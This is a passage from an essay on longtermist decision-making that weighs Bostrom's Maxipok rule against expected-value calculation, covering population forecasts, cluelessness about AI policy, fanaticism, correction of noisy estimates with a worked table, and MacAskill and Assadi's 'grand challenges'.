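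Thorstad's remaining objection is that longtermists often assume people will fill whatever space is available. But birth rates have fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and most demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settled at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people would be born from now on. Bostrom's supposedly conservative figure is over 300,000 times larger.

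Thorstad also applies this objection to Tarsney's model of space settlement, in which people spread at a tenth of the speed of light. If each new colony needs 1,000 years to grow before its people want to settle the next star, about five light years away, the frontier moves at a two-hundredth of the speed of light. Work to prevent extinction then beats health programmes only if the yearly risk is below about 1 in 69,000, compared with 1 in 7,400 at Tarsney's original speed.

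Some of these corrections themselves depend on uncertain forecasts. Thorstad mostly sets aside the possibility that the danger will soon pass, but if it does, a small cut in this century's risk could again be enormously valuable. Birth rates are also hard to project over many centuries, and he acknowledges that the demographers could be wrong. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the future holds 10¹⁶ people, the expected number is still at least 10¹⁵, however few people it holds otherwise.

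The corrections make it harder to justify putting existential risk ahead of everything else, as Maxipok requires. They don't clearly favour trajectory changes, which also lose value if the future is short or sparsely populated. Defenders of simple rules could cite the corrections as evidence that people are bad at expected value calculations, but Maxipok itself rests on calculations of this kind by Bostrom, so people who adopt the rule still rely on them.

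### Distant effects and tiny chances

A more careful calculation won't help if nobody knows whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. It matters little when the unknown effects are equally likely to be good or bad, as when someone helps a stranger across the road. It is more serious when there are substantial reasons to expect either result and no good way to weigh them. Faster economic growth, for example, might give societies more money to spend on safety, but it might also bring dangerous technology sooner.

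A commenter on the newsletter version of Forethought's post considered this the main problem with Maxipok. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI might try to stop or slow its development, or might press on, hoping to learn how to make AI safe before less careful developers build something dangerous. A rule to choose the safer policy is little help to someone who can't tell which policy is safer. The commenter added that pressing on with AI might be the best way to deal even with climate change.

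Suppose slowing AI would either lower existential risk by two percentage points or raise it by two. If the chance that it would lower the risk is 60 per cent, the policy reduces the risk by 0.4 points on average. If the chance is 40 per cent, the policy increases the risk by the same amount. Someone who can't say where the chance falls between 40 and 60 per cent doesn't know whether Maxipok favours the policy.

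The commenter went too far in thinking this made most other discussion meaningless, because there is much less doubt about whether some measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, help or harm. But the difficulty arises at least as often for trajectory changes. Beckstead favoured broad efforts such as better education partly for this reason, but he admitted that the case for them rests on assumptions about how ordinary good deeds affect the far future, and that the size of those effects is extremely hard to estimate.

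A separate problem with maximising expected value is that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a large certain one. A decision rule is called fanatical if, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, people following it should give up the certain benefit for that chance of a large enough prize. Maximising expected value is fanatical if value has no limit. Suppose a foundation can either save a million people for certain or pay for a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy lives. The project's expected value is 100 million lives, so a foundation that maximises expected value should fund it and let the million people die.

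Maximising expected value can mean giving up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a vastly larger one. Most people find that absurd, but it is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Trading a guaranteed benefit for a 99.9 per cent chance of one ten times as large seems sensible. So does repeating the trade, each time reducing the probability by a thousandth of its current value and making the benefit ten times larger. After 20,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. Anyone who prefers the original benefit to the final gamble must either reject one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall.

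Maxipok counts every OK outcome the same, so an option that promises an unimaginably large future can't outweigh one that increases safety more. But the usual argument for putting safety ahead of people alive today multiplies small changes in probability by enormous populations, so it can also be criticized for letting the size of the future dominate the decision. And if Maxipok is followed without exception, even a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of survival justifies making every future in which humanity survives a third worse. Bostrom describes Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which leaves room to refuse that trade.

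### When estimates are mostly noise

People can allow for mistakes in their estimates without giving up on estimation. Suppose a foundation is considering many projects whose true effects on the world's trajectory average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Its estimates of these effects have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a normal distribution, the best guess of a project's true effect is

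estimate × 1² / (1² + 3²) = estimate × 0.1.

An estimated gain of 5 units should therefore be cut to 0.5, and the project still has about a 30 per cent chance of doing harm. Now suppose the foundation estimates that another project, which would reduce existential risk, is worth 1 unit. If the true effects have the same spread but the error is only 0.5, the foundation should multiply this estimate by 0.8. The second project then has the higher expected value, 0.8 units against 0.5, although the original estimate for the first was five times as large.

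The problem gets worse when people search for the best project, because the highest estimate is probably much too high. If the foundation chose the highest of 100 trajectory estimates, that estimate would average nearly 8 units, while the true effect would average less than 1.

The next table compares three ways for the foundation to choose one project out of 100. Each project has a trajectory impact and an independent existential impact, and the true existential impacts also average zero with a standard deviation of 1. With the rule, the foundation picks the project with the highest estimated existential impact. With raw estimates, it picks the project with the highest estimated total impact. With corrected estimates, it reduces each estimate to allow for error before picking the highest total. The last three columns show the average true gain from each method, in units.

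| Spread of true trajectory impacts | Error in trajectory estimates | Error in existential estimates | Rule | Raw estimates | Corrected estimates |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the top row, the foundation knows existential impacts exactly but can barely estimate trajectory impacts. Following the rule is much better than trusting the raw estimates, and nearly as good as correcting them. The rule does worse if trajectory estimates are more accurate, or if projects differ more in their true effects on the quality of the future. It also does worse if existential impacts are just as hard to estimate, as the commenter on AI policy suggested they might be.

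In these examples, corrected estimates always do at least as well as the rule, because the foundation can give less weight to trajectory estimates that are less reliable. But it must know how unreliable they are. If it thinks their error is 0.5 when it is really 3, its average gain in the top row falls to about 1.7 units, well below the gain from following the rule. Maxipok is therefore most useful to people who are overconfident about how well they can predict the quality of the future.

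The size of the correction also depends on how common exceptional projects are. Suppose 1 project in 100 comes from an exceptional group whose true effects have a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 5 still shrinks to about 0.5, since the project is probably an ordinary one with a large error. But an estimate of 15 shrinks only to about 13.6, because an ordinary project would almost never produce an estimate that high. Someone who follows the rule would ignore both estimates and so miss the rare project that deserves attention even after the correction.

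### The proposal to tackle grand challenges

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to work on "grand challenges". An event is a grand challenge if people's decisions about it could raise or lower the future's expected value by 0.1 per cent or more. Their examples include the legal rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the institutions in place when people develop artificial general intelligence. They don't recommend calculating the expected value of every action.

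Some of MacAskill and Assadi's suggestions would delay permanent decisions. For example, governments could temporarily ban the settlement of space, or write clauses into major treaties that require countries to approve them again later. Other suggestions concern what people eventually decide. They argue that no single country or company should dominate the institutions that govern advanced AI, and that people should have time to reflect on their values before deciding. They summarise their advice as avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that happen, which is about as short as Maxipok.

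A grand challenge is still a yes-or-no category, but its threshold is far lower than that of existential catastrophe, and gains count as well as losses. A treaty that could make the future 2 per cent better qualifies, as does one that could make it 2 per cent worse. Extinction risks also qualify if people's decisions could change them enough. If governments could halve a 1 per cent risk of extinction, doing so would be worth about 0.5 per cent of the future's value.

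A low threshold leaves out less value, but it can still exclude good projects. If Ord's figure for natural existential risks is right, eliminating all of them this century would add only about 0.01 per cent to expected value, so protecting the Earth from asteroids doesn't count as a grand challenge. Yet Thorstad reports that Greaves and MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved. He would dispute the calculation, but if it is roughly right, the small size of the problem was no reason to refuse funding.

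The category also depends on how people divide decisions into events. Twenty separate rules for governing space might each change expected value by 0.06 per cent, so none would qualify alone, even though together they might change it by more than 1 per cent.

Noisy estimates can also make too many events appear to pass the threshold. Suppose the true effects of possible events on expected value average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent, and people's estimates have an error of 0.3 per cent. About a third of the events would actually pass the threshold in one direction or the other, but about three-quarters would appear to. People who used the category only to choose research topics could correct these mistakes later. If they used it to decide where to spend money, they would still need a way to rank the many events that passed.

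### Combining the rule and the calculation

In his email, Bostrom defended existential risk as a simple concept but accepted that a more careful analysis should include effects it leaves out. This position would allow people to use the yes-or-no category in public and to sort problems initially, then use expected value to compare particular projects.

A simple rule used as a first filter can discard valuable projects before anyone calculates their expected value. If a foundation with 200 proposals rejects every one that doesn't reduce existential risk, it could lose a project that would make the future much better if humanity survives. It could use a wider first test, such as whether a proposal might affect the risk of an existential catastrophe or a decision that will be hard to reverse. It might then compare ten proposals in full, correcting for uncertain estimates.

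The foundation could instead start from Maxipok and look for harmful side effects. If a project cuts existential risk from 20 to 19 per cent, the foundation would investigate further only if the project could plausibly cause a permanent loss of more than 1.2 per cent of the future's value, which would cancel the benefit. It wouldn't need a precise estimate of the harm to make that judgement. This check would identify a case like Strong World Government, but it wouldn't find projects whose main benefit is a better future.

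A different compromise is to replace Maxipok with another simple aim. In the same email, Bostrom suggested working towards a civilisation that people could trust to settle moral questions well where they can be settled, and to find widely acceptable compromises where they can't. He called this a promising convergence point for action. A reader of Forethought's post similarly thought that, once humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the most important things are whether people set up a thorough process for reflecting on what to do with the future, and how much of their resources they then use as that process recommends.

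If there is a 60 per cent chance of such a process, and people would use half their resources as it recommends, the expected value is about 30 per cent of the possible value. Raising the share of resources from 50 to 60 per cent would add 6 percentage points, but this gain wouldn't count under Maxipok. These figures hold only if the process gives the right answers and other uses of resources are worth almost nothing, and both assumptions are doubtful.

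Keeping the binary for public use has its own drawback, because people who learn a slogan tend to act on it. Beckstead wrote his essay partly because many effective altruists cited Bostrom's argument as their main reason for thinking that the best charities must focus on existential risk. Many of them also believed that the best way to reduce that risk was to plan against specific catastrophes, though Maxipok doesn't require this.
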